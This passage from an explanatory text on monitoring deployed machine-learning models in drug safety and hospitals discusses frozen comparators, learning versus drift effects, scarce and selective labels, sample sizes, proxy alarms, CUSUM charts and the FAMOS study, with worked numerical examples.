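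They tested these measures on simulated changes in a collection of chest X-rays. They trained an image classifier, updated it four times and varied the mix of patients at each step, with the populations defined by image archive and X-ray technique. Every test set had 150 patients with the disease and 150 without, so prevalence stayed constant. They measured performance by how well the model ranked patients with the disease above those without it, and repeated each experiment 25 times.

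When one population gradually replaced another, learning closely followed potential, and performance stayed fairly level because two effects roughly cancelled out. In a variant where updates could change only the last layer of the network, learning fell short of potential at every update and performance slowly declined.

One experiment introduced a third, unfamiliar population at the third update. Performance peaked at the second update, but potential was lowest there, so the peak owed more to easier test data than to a better model. At the third update, performance dipped although learning rose sharply. Judging the updates by performance alone would therefore have wrongly favoured the second over the third.

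These were controlled simulations, repeated 25 times, in which every image had a label. A drug-safety department has only one history to analyse and has to pay specialists to label its data.

### What a frozen comparator needs

The company must be able to run the comparator with the model parameters, decision threshold, text-preparation software, and any prompt or store of past cases kept as they were at go-live, because all of these affect the output. If the company lowered the threshold in March and recall rose, running the old parameters with the new threshold would leave the effect of that change out of the comparison. A generative model also needs several runs, because its answers ordinarily vary from one run to the next.

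After a dictionary revision, the go-live version of a coding model will keep producing terms that the revision retired, and a strict scorer will count all of them as errors. That is fair if the company wants to know how the untouched system would perform today. But a simple table that converts old terms to new ones might remove most of these errors. If the company would have added such a table anyway, the go-live version should be scored with the table in place. Otherwise, the updated model will get credit for an improvement that required no learning.

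The comparison also needs fresh reference labels, since nobody can calculate recall on current reports without knowing which of them are serious. Labels from routine work can be biased towards the current version, because reviewers saw its suggestions. Suppose two versions of a coding model disagree on 100 reports and each is right on 50. If reviewers accepted 20 of the current version's 50 wrong codes, it will appear right on 70 reports and the other version on 30. The labels should therefore come from specialists who have seen neither version's output.

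When a convention has changed, relabelling the old reports can divide the drift effect further. In the example where the comparator scores 0.84, suppose specialists relabel the go-live reports under the new convention and the go-live version's recall on them drops from 0.92 to 0.87. The new convention then accounts for 0.05 of the drift effect, and changes in the reports account for the remaining 0.03. CIOMS advises developers to check that old human labels meet current definitions and to leave out those based on outdated principles.

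An observed change can be small enough to be chance even when the learning and drift effects that make it up are not. Suppose the company has 500 serious reports from each date. The observed fall of 0.02 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.035, so it could easily be chance. The learning effect compares both versions on the same 500 reports, so only the reports on which they disagree contribute to it. If the current version finds 50 that the comparator misses, and the comparator finds 20 that the current version misses, the learning effect is 0.06, with a margin of about 0.03. The drift effect is −0.08, with a margin of about 0.04. Both effects are about twice their margins, so chance is unlikely to explain either.

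Specialists can find out whether learning has helped by reading fewer reports than they would need to measure recall. At a prevalence of 10%, finding 500 serious reports means reading about 5,000. If the two versions disagree on only 300 of those 5,000, specialists can read just the 300. Suppose they find 50 serious reports that only the current version flagged and 20 that only the comparator flagged. The current version then found 30 more serious reports than the comparator, however many both versions found or missed. Specialists would still need the total number of serious reports to calculate the change in recall or the drift effect.

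CIOMS recommends inspecting the cases that two methods classify differently, because they show where an improvement comes from. It also warns that a test set made by labelling everything a model flags can measure only that model's precision. An updated version will flag some reports that the old one did not, and those reports have no labels yet.

### Which reports and which earlier version

The sizes of the learning and drift effects depend on the order of comparison. The split above changes the reports first, with the go-live model in place, and then changes the model. The company could equally change the model first and test the current version on the stored go-live reports. Suppose its recall on them is 0.89:

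| | Go-live reports | Current reports |
|---|---|---|
| Go-live version | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Current version | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Learning raised recall by 0.06 on current reports but lowered it by 0.03 on the go-live reports. Drift lowered recall by 0.08 for the go-live version of the model but raised it by 0.01 for the current version. The total change is −0.02 whichever effect is calculated first. The measured effect of learning depends on which reports are used because the updates adapted the model to the current reports.

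Averaging the two orders gives a learning effect of +0.015 and a drift effect of −0.035. These averages don't depend on the order, but they are of little use to a manager deciding which version should handle tomorrow's reports. The comparison on current reports matters most for that decision, as long as tomorrow's reports resemble today's. If the current reports come from a vaccination campaign that is about to end, the go-live reports may be the better guide.

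Burgon and colleagues measure the old abilities separately and call this retention. They test the current version on all the earlier datasets and average the scores, giving less weight to older data. In the setting they used, each dataset has about 61% of the weight of the next newer one. They say low retention is a concern when the earlier datasets still represent part of the population the device should serve.

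Their choice of the previous version as the comparator also affects the result. Suppose a company updates its model once during a vaccination campaign and once after it:

| | Reports at go-live | Reports during the campaign | Reports after the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-live version | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Version after one update | not tested | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Version after two updates | not tested | not tested | 0.90 |

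The campaign update gained 0.03 over the version before it, and the next update gained another 0.04, for a total of 0.07. But the final version beats the go-live version by only 0.01 on the same reports. The campaign update had suited the model to vaccine reports, and most of the next update's gain came from undoing that change. Comparing the latest update with the previous version helps a company decide whether to release it, but only a comparison with the go-live version shows the effect of the whole series, as with the small monthly losses described earlier.

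### When the model influences the reports

The split assumes that the current reports would have arrived whichever model was running. This fails when the model influences the reports. Suppose a company's online form uses AI to ask follow-up questions, and an update makes it ask every patient about hospital stays. The reports become more explicit, and even the go-live version of the triage model would do better on them. The calculation would attribute the improvement to drift, although the update to the form's AI caused it.

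In hospitals, this kind of influence can mean that retraining a model makes it worse. The trade magazine OR Manager (2023) describes a simulation in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* based on 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston. In the simulation, retraining a model already in use could worsen its performance because its use had changed the relation between patients' signs and their outcomes. For example, if a warning leads to treatment and the patient survives, the new training data show a dangerous sign followed by a good outcome.

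Triage of case reports does not have quite this problem, because moving a report up the queue does not change whether the patient was in hospital. A closer parallel is when an accepted suggestion becomes a training label. Still, the simulation is a reason not to treat every decline as drift and respond by retraining. Comparing the current model with one that has not been retrained would at least show whether the latest update helped on the reports now arriving.

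### How static clinical models have declined

For a static model, fₜ and f₀ are the same, so the learning effect is zero. Any change in its performance beyond chance variation is a drift effect. Hospitals provide the best evidence of such changes, because researchers can test an old prediction model on years of later patient records.

Guan and colleagues describe a study by Young and Steele that used 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland hospitals from 2016 to 2018. The researchers built models to predict, at emergency admission, whether a patient would die in hospital, and followed the four best models for 2.5 years. The models remained effective for more than a year after training, then needed retraining because their performance gradually declined. Guan and colleagues do not give the size of the decline, so the study supports regular checks more strongly than it supports any particular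 retraining interval.

In the Maryland study, cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the development data for testing, was a poor guide to how long the models would remain reliable. The held-back records come from the same period as the rest, so they contain none of the later changes.

In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied models that predict the risk of death after heart surgery, using data from UK operations between 2012 and 2019. According to Guan and colleagues, Dong's team found strong evidence that performance declined across five machine-learning models and linked the decline to changes in the data and in the importance of different variables.

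Other studies found that one aspect of performance remained stable while another declined. Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher scores to patients who will have the outcome than to those who won't. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual risks. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of patients with a predicted risk of 80% have the outcome. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* compares seven modelling methods for predicting hospital-acquired kidney injury and death within 30 days, using admissions to US veterans' hospitals. Discrimination remained stable with all seven.

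Guan and colleagues report that calibration worsened over nine years in seven models of acute kidney injury because the injury's frequency and its relation to the predictors had changed. They report that Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) found similar results in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, using models built on admissions from 2006.

Whether a model has declined can therefore depend on the measure. Suppose a safety department prioritizes every report with at least a 20% predicted chance of being serious. If serious cases become half as common and nothing else changes, the model still ranks reports as well as before, and its recall is unchanged. But its scores are now too high, and many of the prioritized reports have less than a 20% chance of being serious. A department that tracked only discrimination would miss this, and its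 reviewers would work through more false alarms for each serious case.

Some declines are sudden. Guan and colleagues cite a model trained on emergency-department data from before COVID-19 that did worse during the pandemic, when the importance of respiratory features changed. The Maryland models lasted for more than a year, so a schedule based on them would have been far too slow for this model.

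The direction of these results probably holds for drug safety, but the rates may not. Death in hospital has a stable definition and appears in the discharge record, whereas many pharmacovigilance labels follow conventions that organisations revise. A revision can cause a large drift effect in a day, but it is easier to prepare for because the organisation knows when the new convention takes effect and can relabel a test set beforehand.

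None of these measurements comes from a live pharmacovigilance system. The 41% precision that Barrett and colleagues reported for vigiMatch was measured on a live system, but a single figure cannot show whether a system has improved or declined. That requires a comparable measurement from go-live. If the model learns, it also requires the go-live version's score on current reports.

Few machine learning monitoring methods have been tested in live use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, of which 78 presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine of the 78 evaluated it in live production, while 24 reported offline or controlled tests and 45 offered no formal evaluation. In healthcare, Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of the AI tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance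 after deployment. An organisation without a plan before go-live may overwrite the version it later needs as a frozen comparator.

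## Measuring accuracy when the right answers are late, partial and rare

A frozen comparator can separate learning from drift only if someone knows the right answers for current reports, but in live use, reports arrive without reference labels.

Labels are also expensive. Schmider, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in Pharmacovigilance*, describe case processing as the biggest cost driver in a company's pharmacovigilance budget. A company that automates this work would lose the saving if it paid specialists to repeat it on every report to score the system, so it will have labels for only some reports.

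### Late and disputed answers

A hospital discharge letter may show weeks later that a case was serious after all. In signal detection, it can take years to confirm that a drug causes a reaction.

Delays in confirming side effects can make a signal detector appear to be getting worse when it isn't. In a hypothetical example, a detector highlights 40 drug–event pairs every quarter, of which 12 are real side effects. Assessors confirm 3 of the 12 within three months and the rest by the end of two years. After two years, they have confirmed 30% of the oldest quarter's pairs but only about 8% of the newest quarter's. A chart of these percentages by quarter slopes downwards, although the detector has not changed. Comparing all quarters at the same age, such as six months after highlighting, removes the slope but delays every result by six months.

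A department that can't wait for the right answers can test its detector on past signals. CIOMS considers these a more relevant test than well-known side effects, because people report the two differently. A time-indexed reference set gives the date when each side effect became known, so testers can limit the detector to reports from before that date. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (2026) presents such a set for medicines with EU-wide authorisation and compares it with older reference sets. For one older set, on children's medicines, reviewers could classify only 127 of 256 drug–event pairs, 37 as side effects and 90 as not. For a set on childhood vaccines, they could not classify 51 of 182 pairs.

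Specialists also disagree about individual reports. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports*, a preprint on vigiMatch, had a physician and a colleague label the same suspected duplicates. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.67:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

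The two therefore achieved about two-thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance. Some of the disagreement may be due to pairs of short, similar reports that contain too little information to settle the question.

When relevant reports are rare, even a low rate of labelling mistakes can distort measured recall. For example, suppose a model flags exactly the 100 truly relevant reports in a set of 10,000. The specialists recognise all 100 but also wrongly mark 1% of the other 9,900 as relevant, which adds 99. Measured recall is then 100 out of 199, or about 50%, even though the model made no mistakes. If the specialists make half as many mistakes the next quarter, measured recall rises to about 67% without any change in the model.

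CIOMS recommends an explicit labelling guideline and suggests that several assessors label at least part of the same data. But if two assessors read every report, a fixed budget covers half as many reports.

### What partial checking hides

In the earlier example, the database recorded every unflagged report as not serious, so measured recall was 100%. Such records can also hide a decline. Suppose a triage system receives 10,000 reports a quarter, 1,000 of them serious, and specialists again read only the reports it flags.

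| | First quarter | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Serious reports received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Serious reports flagged and confirmed | 900 | 800 |
| Serious reports not flagged and never read | 100 | 200 |
| True recall | 90% | 80% |
| Recall measured against the records | 100% | 100% |

The system misses twice as many serious reports in the later quarter, but measured recall stays the same. Measured recall would be 100% even if the system had found only ten serious reports.

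Statisticians call such labels selective because past decisions determine which outcomes are observed. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) developed a correction for selective labels in a population that has also changed. On intensive-care records, its estimates were closer to a model's true error than those from methods that dealt with only one of the two problems. These corrections use labelled cases to represent similar unlabelled ones. They can't help if specialists never read unflagged reports, because the labels then contain no information about what the system misses.

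The department therefore has to read a random sample of unflagged reports. Suppose the system also raises 600 false alarms each quarter, which leaves 8,500 unflagged reports in the first quarter and 8,600 in the later one. Specialists read 500 of these each quarter and find 6 serious cases in the first and 12 in the later one. Each report in the first sample represents 17 unflagged reports, so the system missed about 102 serious cases, and its estimated recall is 900 out of 1,002, or 90%. The same calculation for the later quarter gives about 80%.

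These estimates are close to the truth but imprecise. The 95% range is about 80 to 96% for the first quarter and 69 to 88% for the later one. Chance could easily explain finding 12 missed cases instead of 6, so the department still couldn't be sure that recall had fallen.

### The cost of rarity

A standard formula gives the number of relevant reports, *n*, that a department needs from each of two periods to detect a change in recall from p₁ to p₂:

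n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the two-sided significance level at 5%, the risk of announcing a change when there is none. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 95% to 90%, the result is about 430 reports, all of which must be truly relevant. Specialists have to read randomly selected reports to find them without relying on the system.

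| Fall in recall | Relevant reports needed per period | Random reports to read at 10% prevalence | Random reports to read at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 140 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| 95% to 90% | 430 | 4,300 | 43,000 |
| 95% to 93% | 2,200 | 22,000 | 220,000 |

At two minutes per report, one specialist would need about 36 working weeks to read 43,000 reports, and the comparison needs that many from each period. A department that receives 500 reports a week would need 86 weeks to collect enough for one period. By then, the model and the reports could have changed several times.

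Precision takes much less work to measure than recall, because specialists only have to read flagged reports. This is one reason organisations often know their false alarm rate better than the number of cases they miss.

Duplicate detection has the most extreme imbalance. CIOMS calculated that one in 10 million random pairs is a true duplicate. At that rate, finding 430 true duplicates by random sampling would mean reading about 4.3 billion pairs.

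Barrett and colleagues call random sampling of duplicates intractable. To measure precision, they ran random pairs of VigiBase reports through vigiMatch2025, the proposed successor to vigiMatch2017, until it had flagged 100 pairs of drug reports, which took 20.5 billion pairs. A physician judged 54 of the 100 to be true duplicates. With vigiMatch2017, it took 22.2 billion pairs to flag 100, of which 41 were true duplicates.

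Both versions processed the same stream of pairs, so these counts can also be used to compare recall. The new version found 2.63 true duplicates per billion pairs and the old one 1.85, which suggests that the new version finds about 40% more, though this estimate is rough because the counts are small. As with a frozen comparator, the comparison doesn't require the total number of true cases.

Barrett and colleagues measured recall on five sets of duplicates that people had already identified. vigiMatch2025 found between 40% and 86% of the drug duplicates, depending on the set. Three of the sets contain unusually many reports that carry the identification number of an earlier copy, which the model uses as evidence. Such links are rare elsewhere in VigiBase. National centres had also confirmed some duplicates using details missing from VigiBase's anonymised copies, so even a careful human reader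 of VigiBase could not have found them all. A recall figure therefore means little unless the test set is known, and comparing this year's result on one set with last year's on another would not show whether recall had changed.

### Test sets with extra relevant cases

To avoid reading tens of thousands of irrelevant reports, developers often enrich a test set with relevant cases until these make up a large share of it. Norén, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, describe two ways such sets can make a model look better than it is.

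A test set with an unrealistic balance of relevant and irrelevant cases can overstate a model's precision. For example, a model might find 90% of relevant reports and wrongly flag 5% of the others. In an enriched test set with 500 reports of each kind, it flags 450 relevant reports and 25 others, so its precision is 95%. In 100,000 live reports with a prevalence of 1%, it flags 900 relevant reports and 4,950 others, so its precision is 15% and reviewers reject more than five flagged reports for every one they keep.

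Overall accuracy is even less informative at low prevalence. A program that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of these live reports.

The other problem is a lack of difficult relevant cases, which inflates measured recall. Suppose developers collect fainting reports for a test set by searching for words such as "fainted" and "collapsed". These words appear in 80% of true fainting reports, and the model finds 95% of them. The other 20% use phrases such as "everything went dark", and the model finds only half of those. True recall is 86%, but measured recall is 95% because the test set contains only the easy reports. If new patient groups raise the share of reports with unusual phrases to 40%, true recall drops to 77%, while recall on the fixed test set stays at 95%.

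A set built with the help of software has the same weakness. The FDA gave Barrett and colleagues 555 usable duplicate pairs that its detection system had found and a reviewer had confirmed. The set excludes any duplicates that system missed, so it may favour detectors that work in a similar way.

CIOMS accepts enriching test sets with rare positive cases, but wants organisations to acknowledge the enrichment and assess its effects. It also recommends a separate random sample for measuring precision. Norén and colleagues propose examining individual cases in a structured way alongside the statistics. This could reveal, for example, that every fainting report in a test set uses the same few words.

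### Signs that need no labels

Between audits, a department can track proxies, which are measurements that may change along with accuracy but require no labels. Software can update them daily at little cost.

One proxy is the distance between current reports and those from go-live. Suppose doctors sent 70% of reports at go-live, patients 20% and pharmacists 10%, and the shares are now 50%, 40% and 10%. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.2, which means a fifth of the reports would have to come from a different group to restore the old mix. For free text, software can convert each report into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measure distances between the lists.

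A change in the reports may not affect accuracy. With 100,000 reports in each period, a rise in the share of female patients from 60.0% to 60.6% is statistically significant, but it's unlikely to matter for triage. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises shift detectors for ignoring how much a shift affects performance, and uses disagreement between models as the warning sign instead. If two models classify a report differently, at least one is wrong. But two models trained on the same old reports can make the same mistake on a new one.

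Dolin and colleagues recommend separate statistical tests for a change in the input data and a loss of performance. The performance test checks whether the loss exceeds a tolerance the organisation set beforehand, such as three percentage points of recall. Unlike the test on input data, it needs labels.

A department can also track the share of reports that the system flags. As in the first triage example, a fall in this rate can mean either fewer serious cases or a worse model. The rate can also stay steady while the model gets worse. If recall fell from 90% to 80% while false alarms rose from 600 to 700, the triage system would flag 1,500 reports in both quarters.

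Confidence scores allow a direct estimate of recall if the model is well calibrated. The sum of the scores is then the expected number of serious reports:

estimated recall = sum of the scores of flagged reports ÷ sum of the scores of all reports

In the first quarter of the triage example, the 1,500 flagged reports might have an average score of 0.60, for a total of 900. The 8,500 unflagged reports might average 0.012, for a total of 102. Estimated recall is 900 out of 1,002, or about 90%, and no one has to read a report to calculate it.

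Another method reweights old labelled reports to match the current mix. If the model found 95% of serious reports from doctors and 80% of those from patients, and doctors sent 70% of the serious reports, overall recall was 90.5%. If doctors now send only 40%, recall should be about 86%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that such methods usually assume that only the mix of inputs has changed, not the relation between reports and right answers.

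A revised convention breaks this assumption. If the rule change on emergency-department nights described earlier means that another 100 unflagged reports count as serious, true recall drops from 90% to 82% (900 out of 1,100). But patients write the same texts as before and the model gives them the same scores, so input distance, flagging rate and average confidence all stay the same, and no calculation based on them could detect the drop.

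*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) states that unlabelled data cannot determine a model's performance without an assumption that links its behaviour on the validation data to its correctness on the new data. The paper presents MOVAL, a tool that estimates performance from confidence scores, and finds that the link held when a different scanner or site changed the inputs but left their relation to the outputs largely intact. For more severe changes, the paper recommends checking the estimate against a small labelled sample.

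A proxy alarm is therefore a reason to collect labels. It doesn't establish whether accuracy has changed, in which direction, or what type of drift is involved. Accuracy can also change without triggering an alarm.

### Deciding when a change deserves an alarm

Proxies vary from week to week even when nothing is wrong, so a control chart compares each new value with the range expected from a stable process. The simplest kind raises an alarm only when a single value falls outside that range, so it can miss a small but lasting change for months. Dolin and colleagues point out that most statistical tests detect abrupt changes better than gradual ones.

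Testing more often doesn't solve this on its own, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. A department that ran an independent test every month at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations over time. To watch for a fall in the flagging rate, the department calculates

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (expected rate − observed rate) ÷ SD − k)

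SD is the standard deviation, which measures the usual weekly variation. The allowance *k* stops small deviations from increasing the sum, and the maximum keeps the sum from falling below zero, so a run of high weeks can't offset a later fall. The department investigates when C exceeds a limit, *h*.

Suppose the expected rate is 15%, the standard deviation is 1 percentage point, k is 0.5 and h is 4. The rate then falls to around 14%:

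| Week | Flagging rate | Standardised fall minus k | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 13.8% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 14.1% | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 13.5% | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 14.0% | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 14.3% | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 13.7% | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 13.9% | 0.6 | 4.5 |

The chart raises an alarm in week 8. A simple chart with a limit three standard deviations below the expected rate, at 12%, would not have raised an alarm for any of these values, and would take about 44 weeks on average to detect a fall of this size.

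The choice of *h* involves a trade-off between delay and false alarms. If the weekly values vary independently and follow a bell curve, the averages are roughly these:

| Limit h | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect a lasting fall of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6 |
| 4 | 340 | 8 |
| 5 | 930 | 10 |

Raising the limit from 3 to 5 delays detection by about four weeks but makes false alarms almost eight times rarer. The right setting depends on how much harm late detection does compared with a false alarm. Missing life-threatening reactions for four more weeks may be worse than an unnecessary audit every two years, but a department might accept the delay for a tool that sorts literature. CIOMS wants organisations to define monitoring measures in the validation plan, before they see results they might want to explain away.

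The department also has to decide how often to recalculate the expected rate. If it does so every month from recent data, the expected rate adjusts to a slow decline and the chart raises no alarm. But every lasting but harmless change in the reports will eventually raise an alarm if the rate is never updated.

### A simulated trial in two hospital organisations

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) combined several of these proxies in one system, described in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. They tested it at two hospital organisations in Britain's National Health Service, with two commercial products that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays. Because FAMOS is federated, each site analyses its own data and shares only aggregated results. This could help a drug-safety network, since companies and regulators often cannot pool patients' reports.

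The study simulated live use by running 898 old X-rays through the system at one site and 564 at the other. Neither supplier updated its product during the study.

To monitor the inputs, the researchers converted each image into an embedding and reduced it to 27 components. They then measured how far each image lay from the average with Hotelling's T²:

T² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

The vector *x* describes the image, *m* is the average image, and *S* records how much the components vary and how they vary together. With only one component, T² would be the square of the image's distance from the average, measured in standard deviations.

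The system marked 78 of the 898 images at the first site as outliers. Luis and colleagues attribute 90% of these to real image quality issues, mainly poor positioning, although their breakdown covers only 66 images, or 85%. The proxy did find unusual images, but the number of outliers is not evidence of drift, because the researchers had set the limit so that about 10% of these same images would exceed it.

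For the products' outputs, FAMOS used a risk-adjusted CUSUM. A model first estimated from a patient's age and sex the probability, *p*, that the product would report a given finding. In a chart that looks for a doubling of the odds, each X-ray then changes the sum as follows:

- if the product reports the finding, add ln(2 ÷ (1 + p))
- if it does not, subtract ln(1 + p)

A finding therefore adds more when it is unexpected (0.60 when p is 10%, but 0.29 when p is 50%). A second chart tested for a halving of the odds. The researchers set each limit by simulating 5,000 stable sequences and choosing a value that gave a false alarm in about 5% of them. A triage chart could work the same way, using the type of reporter and the drug instead of age and sex.

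Most findings remained stable. One product triggered three alarms because it reported one finding too often and two others too rarely. The other product triggered one alarm. Neither product had changed, so the alarms could be due to a difference in the patients or images, or to chance. At a 5% false alarm rate, 80 charts would produce about four alarms even if nothing were wrong. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for running many charts.

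FAMOS also tracked how often readers accepted the products' results. Each site had four readers, who each judged 180 X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Agreement showed no trend at the first site but rose at the second, where the fitted model implies an increase from about 70% to 83% over the ten sessions. The readers may have become less critical, or they may have learned when to trust the product, but the study had no reference labels to show which. No individual reader's chart crossed its limits, and one reader's agreement declined.

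The study shows that hospitals can run such a system on site, with results appearing on the dashboard after about 20 seconds. It doesn't show that the system would catch a failing model, because the researchers did not introduce a known fault or measure the products' accuracy. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

The platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second site's data too late, so the study's input and output results cover only the first site. In drug safety, a label can arrive years after the report, so deleting the data after 30 days would make it impossible to check most alarms against the eventual label.

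### Getting more from a few labels

Since proxies can't replace labels, a department has to make the best use of the ones it can afford. One way is to let a second model label everything and have specialists correct its overall result from a small sample. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference:

estimated number = number the second model marks + (number specialists mark in the sample − number the second model marks in the sample) × reports per sampled report

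In the first quarter of the triage example, a slower language model might read all 8,500 unflagged reports and mark 150 as serious. Specialists read a random 500 of them and find 6 serious cases, while the model marked 9 in the same sample. Each sampled report represents 17 unflagged reports, so the model's count is reduced by 3 × 17, from 150 to an estimated 99 missed cases. The true number is 100. The estimate doesn't depend on the slower model being right, because the random sample corrects the model's average error.

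*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this idea to continuous monitoring, with examples from image classification, language models and telecommunications. If the second model is a language model used as a judge, CIOMS says it should ideally differ from the model being evaluated, and that people typically need to calibrate it.

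The rarity of serious cases also limits how much the language model helps. The typical error in the estimated number of missed cases would fall only from about 40 to about 37 if the model and the specialists disagreed on 5 of the 500 reports, but to below 20 if they disagreed on just one. Serious cases make up just over 1% of the unflagged reports here, so the model's error rate has to be far lower than that to help much.

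Specialists can also read more of the reports where mistakes are likely. Dolin and colleagues suggest choosing cases the model is uncertain about. Suppose 500 of the unflagged reports scored just below the threshold and contain 70 of the 100 missed cases, while the other 8,000 scored low and contain 30. Instead of choosing 500 at random from all 8,500, specialists read 130 from the first group and 370 from the second. The typical error in the estimated number of missed cases falls from about 40 to about 28. Simple random sampling would need nearly twice as many reports to achieve this.

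The calculation has to weight each case to allow for the unequal sampling. A case found in the uncertain group represents about 4 reports and one in the low-scoring group about 22, so adding up the cases without weights would give the wrong total. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends this weighting to situations where nobody planned the sampling and analysts must estimate each case's chance of getting a label. One of its examples is health data in which people from wealthier areas are more likely to have labels because they can attend appointments more easily. A department that chooses its own sample can record these chances instead of estimating them.

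A model may give a serious report a score close to zero if the report describes a reaction in a way that is new to the model. Specialists will find that mistake only if they read some of the low-scoring group, even though they would expect to find only one or two serious cases in 370 reports.

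## What a black box hides from those who monitor it

A department can estimate how many serious cases its triage model misses by checking a random sample of low-scoring reports. The sample won't show why the model misses them or how it will handle a kind of report that hasn't arrived yet. These questions are hardest to answer when the model is a black box, meaning that people can see its outputs but can't follow the reasons for them. A model can be a black box because it is too complex or because its supplier keeps the details secret. Generative models are harder still to monitor because they may answer the same report differently each time.

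### Models too complex to follow

The owner of a neural network can read every parameter and learn almost nothing about how it works. T5-base, the small language model from the forgetting experiments, has 222 million parameters, none of them labelled with a concept such as "overnight stay". If the email from Lisbon gets a low score, nobody can trace the score to a rule such as "ignore hospital stays unless the patient writes 'admitted'". So the owner can't predict from the parameters how the model will treat an unfamiliar report.

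Because the owner has the model, its staff can still experiment with it. They might change "the hospital kept me overnight" to "the hospital admitted me overnight" and run the email again. If the score jumps from 0.3 to 0.8, the wording matters. They can also remove the drug's name and rerun the email, measure recall separately for patients' and doctors' reports, and keep a frozen copy of the model for comparison.

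*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) recommends that investigators first try to reproduce an error, then test the parts of the system separately to find the one responsible, which is known as ablation. The paper compares this with the investigation of a suspected side effect, in which assessors check whether the reaction clears when the patient stops the drug and whether it returns when the patient takes it again. Neither method requires knowing the mechanism, but an experiment on a model only covers the changes that someone thought to try.

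### What a supplier withholds

CIOMS wants organisations to disclose at least the main features that drive a model's decisions, if known, and details of the data used to train custom-built components. It accepts that publishing all the parameters may not be feasible because of intellectual property, competition or the model's size. An organisation could also refuse to disclose the logic of a simple model, such as a decision tree that anyone could follow.

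If the supplier does not disclose its training data, a company can't tell whether that data includes a public test set. A good score on that test set might then partly reflect memorised answers. The company can reduce this risk by testing the model on reports that arrived after the supplier released that version.

If the supplier does not announce version changes, the company can't know what changed or exactly when. It can still check for changes by sending the same 200 stored reports to the model every week. If the answers suddenly change by more than their usual variation, and the company has not altered its own prompt or settings, the supplier has changed something, possibly the model, a filter or a setting.

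The company can also misjudge updates if the supplier withdraws the go-live version. In the earlier example, the updates lowered recall by 0.03 on the go-live reports but raised it by 0.06 on current ones. With only the go-live version's old outputs, the company could still test the current version on the go-live reports, so it would find the loss of 0.03 and might ask the supplier to reverse the updates. It could not find the gain of 0.06, because that would require running the go-live version on current reports.

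### Different answers to the same report

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. CIOMS considers decision trees and many neural-network classifiers deterministic once trained, although retraining them on the same data may produce different parameters. For generative language models, it suggests measuring output stability as an additional aspect of performance.

Variable output makes it hard to investigate a single decision. If a company reruns the Lisbon email and the model marks it as serious, this doesn't show that the model did so the first time. The company needs a stored copy of the original output.

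Repeated runs can still show whether the model has changed. Suppose a department uses a hosted model to code 200 stored reports twice on the same day in March, and 16 of the codes (8%) differ between the two runs. In June, the department runs the reports again, and 30 of the codes (15%) differ from the first March run. The rise of 7 percentage points slightly exceeds the 95% margin of error of about 6, so the model has probably changed. A second run in June would help show how. If the two June runs also differ on 15% of the reports, the model may only have become less consistent from run to run.

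Average recall also does not show whether a model misses the same reports on every run. A deterministic model with 90% recall misses the same 10 of 100 serious reports every time. A variable model might instead have a 90% chance of flagging each report, so it also misses about 10 per run, but different ones each time. Running the variable model twice and accepting a flag from either run would cut the misses to about 1 in 100 if the runs were independent, while a second run of the deterministic model would find nothing new.

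Some systems let users fix the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices. This makes a result repeatable, but as CIOMS points out, it doesn't make the system more stable. A different seed might still have given the Lisbon email a different code. Users of proprietary models may not be able to fix the seed.

### When a change in behaviour looks like a loss of ability

An early study of hosted models, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), included a task in which GPT-4 had to decide whether a number was prime. Results on such a task are easy to misread if the test contains only primes. Suppose a model cannot recognise primes and always answers "prime". It scores 100%. After an update it always answers "not prime" and scores 0%. The model appears to have lost an ability it never had, when only its default answer has changed. On a test with equal numbers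 of primes and non-primes, it would score 50% both times.

The researchers also read 8 randomly chosen answers from the March version of GPT-4. They found the reasoning mostly sound, and 7 of the 8 conclusions were right. The March version also recognised non-primes divisible by 2 or 5, which a model that always answered "prime" could not have done. Still, 7 out of 8 is compatible with any true success rate from about 47% to almost 100%.

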